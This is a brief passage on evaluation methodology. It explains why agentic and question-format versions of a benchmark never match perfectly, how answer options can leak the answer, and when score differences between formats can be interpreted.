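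The most serious objection is that the formats will never match perfectly. An agentic task includes a search that its question version leaves out, and answer options can give away information that the question does not contain. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows that models can often identify the right answer to a legal question from the options alone when each option is a complete statement of law. Options that only refer back to the question, such as "i and iii", did not have this problem. A researcher can test whether the options give away the answer by removing the question and checking whether the model still beats chance.

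Differences in difficulty partly cancel in a before-and-after comparison because the same items appear both times, but the same loss can still change scores by different amounts in a hard format and an easy one. Imperfect matching therefore matters most for small interactions. If agentic scores fell by 30 points while the single-step and bridging versions stayed the same, a slight mismatch in content could hardly be the cause. A 3-point difference in loss between formats would be much harder to interpret, even with enough items to show it was not due to chance.
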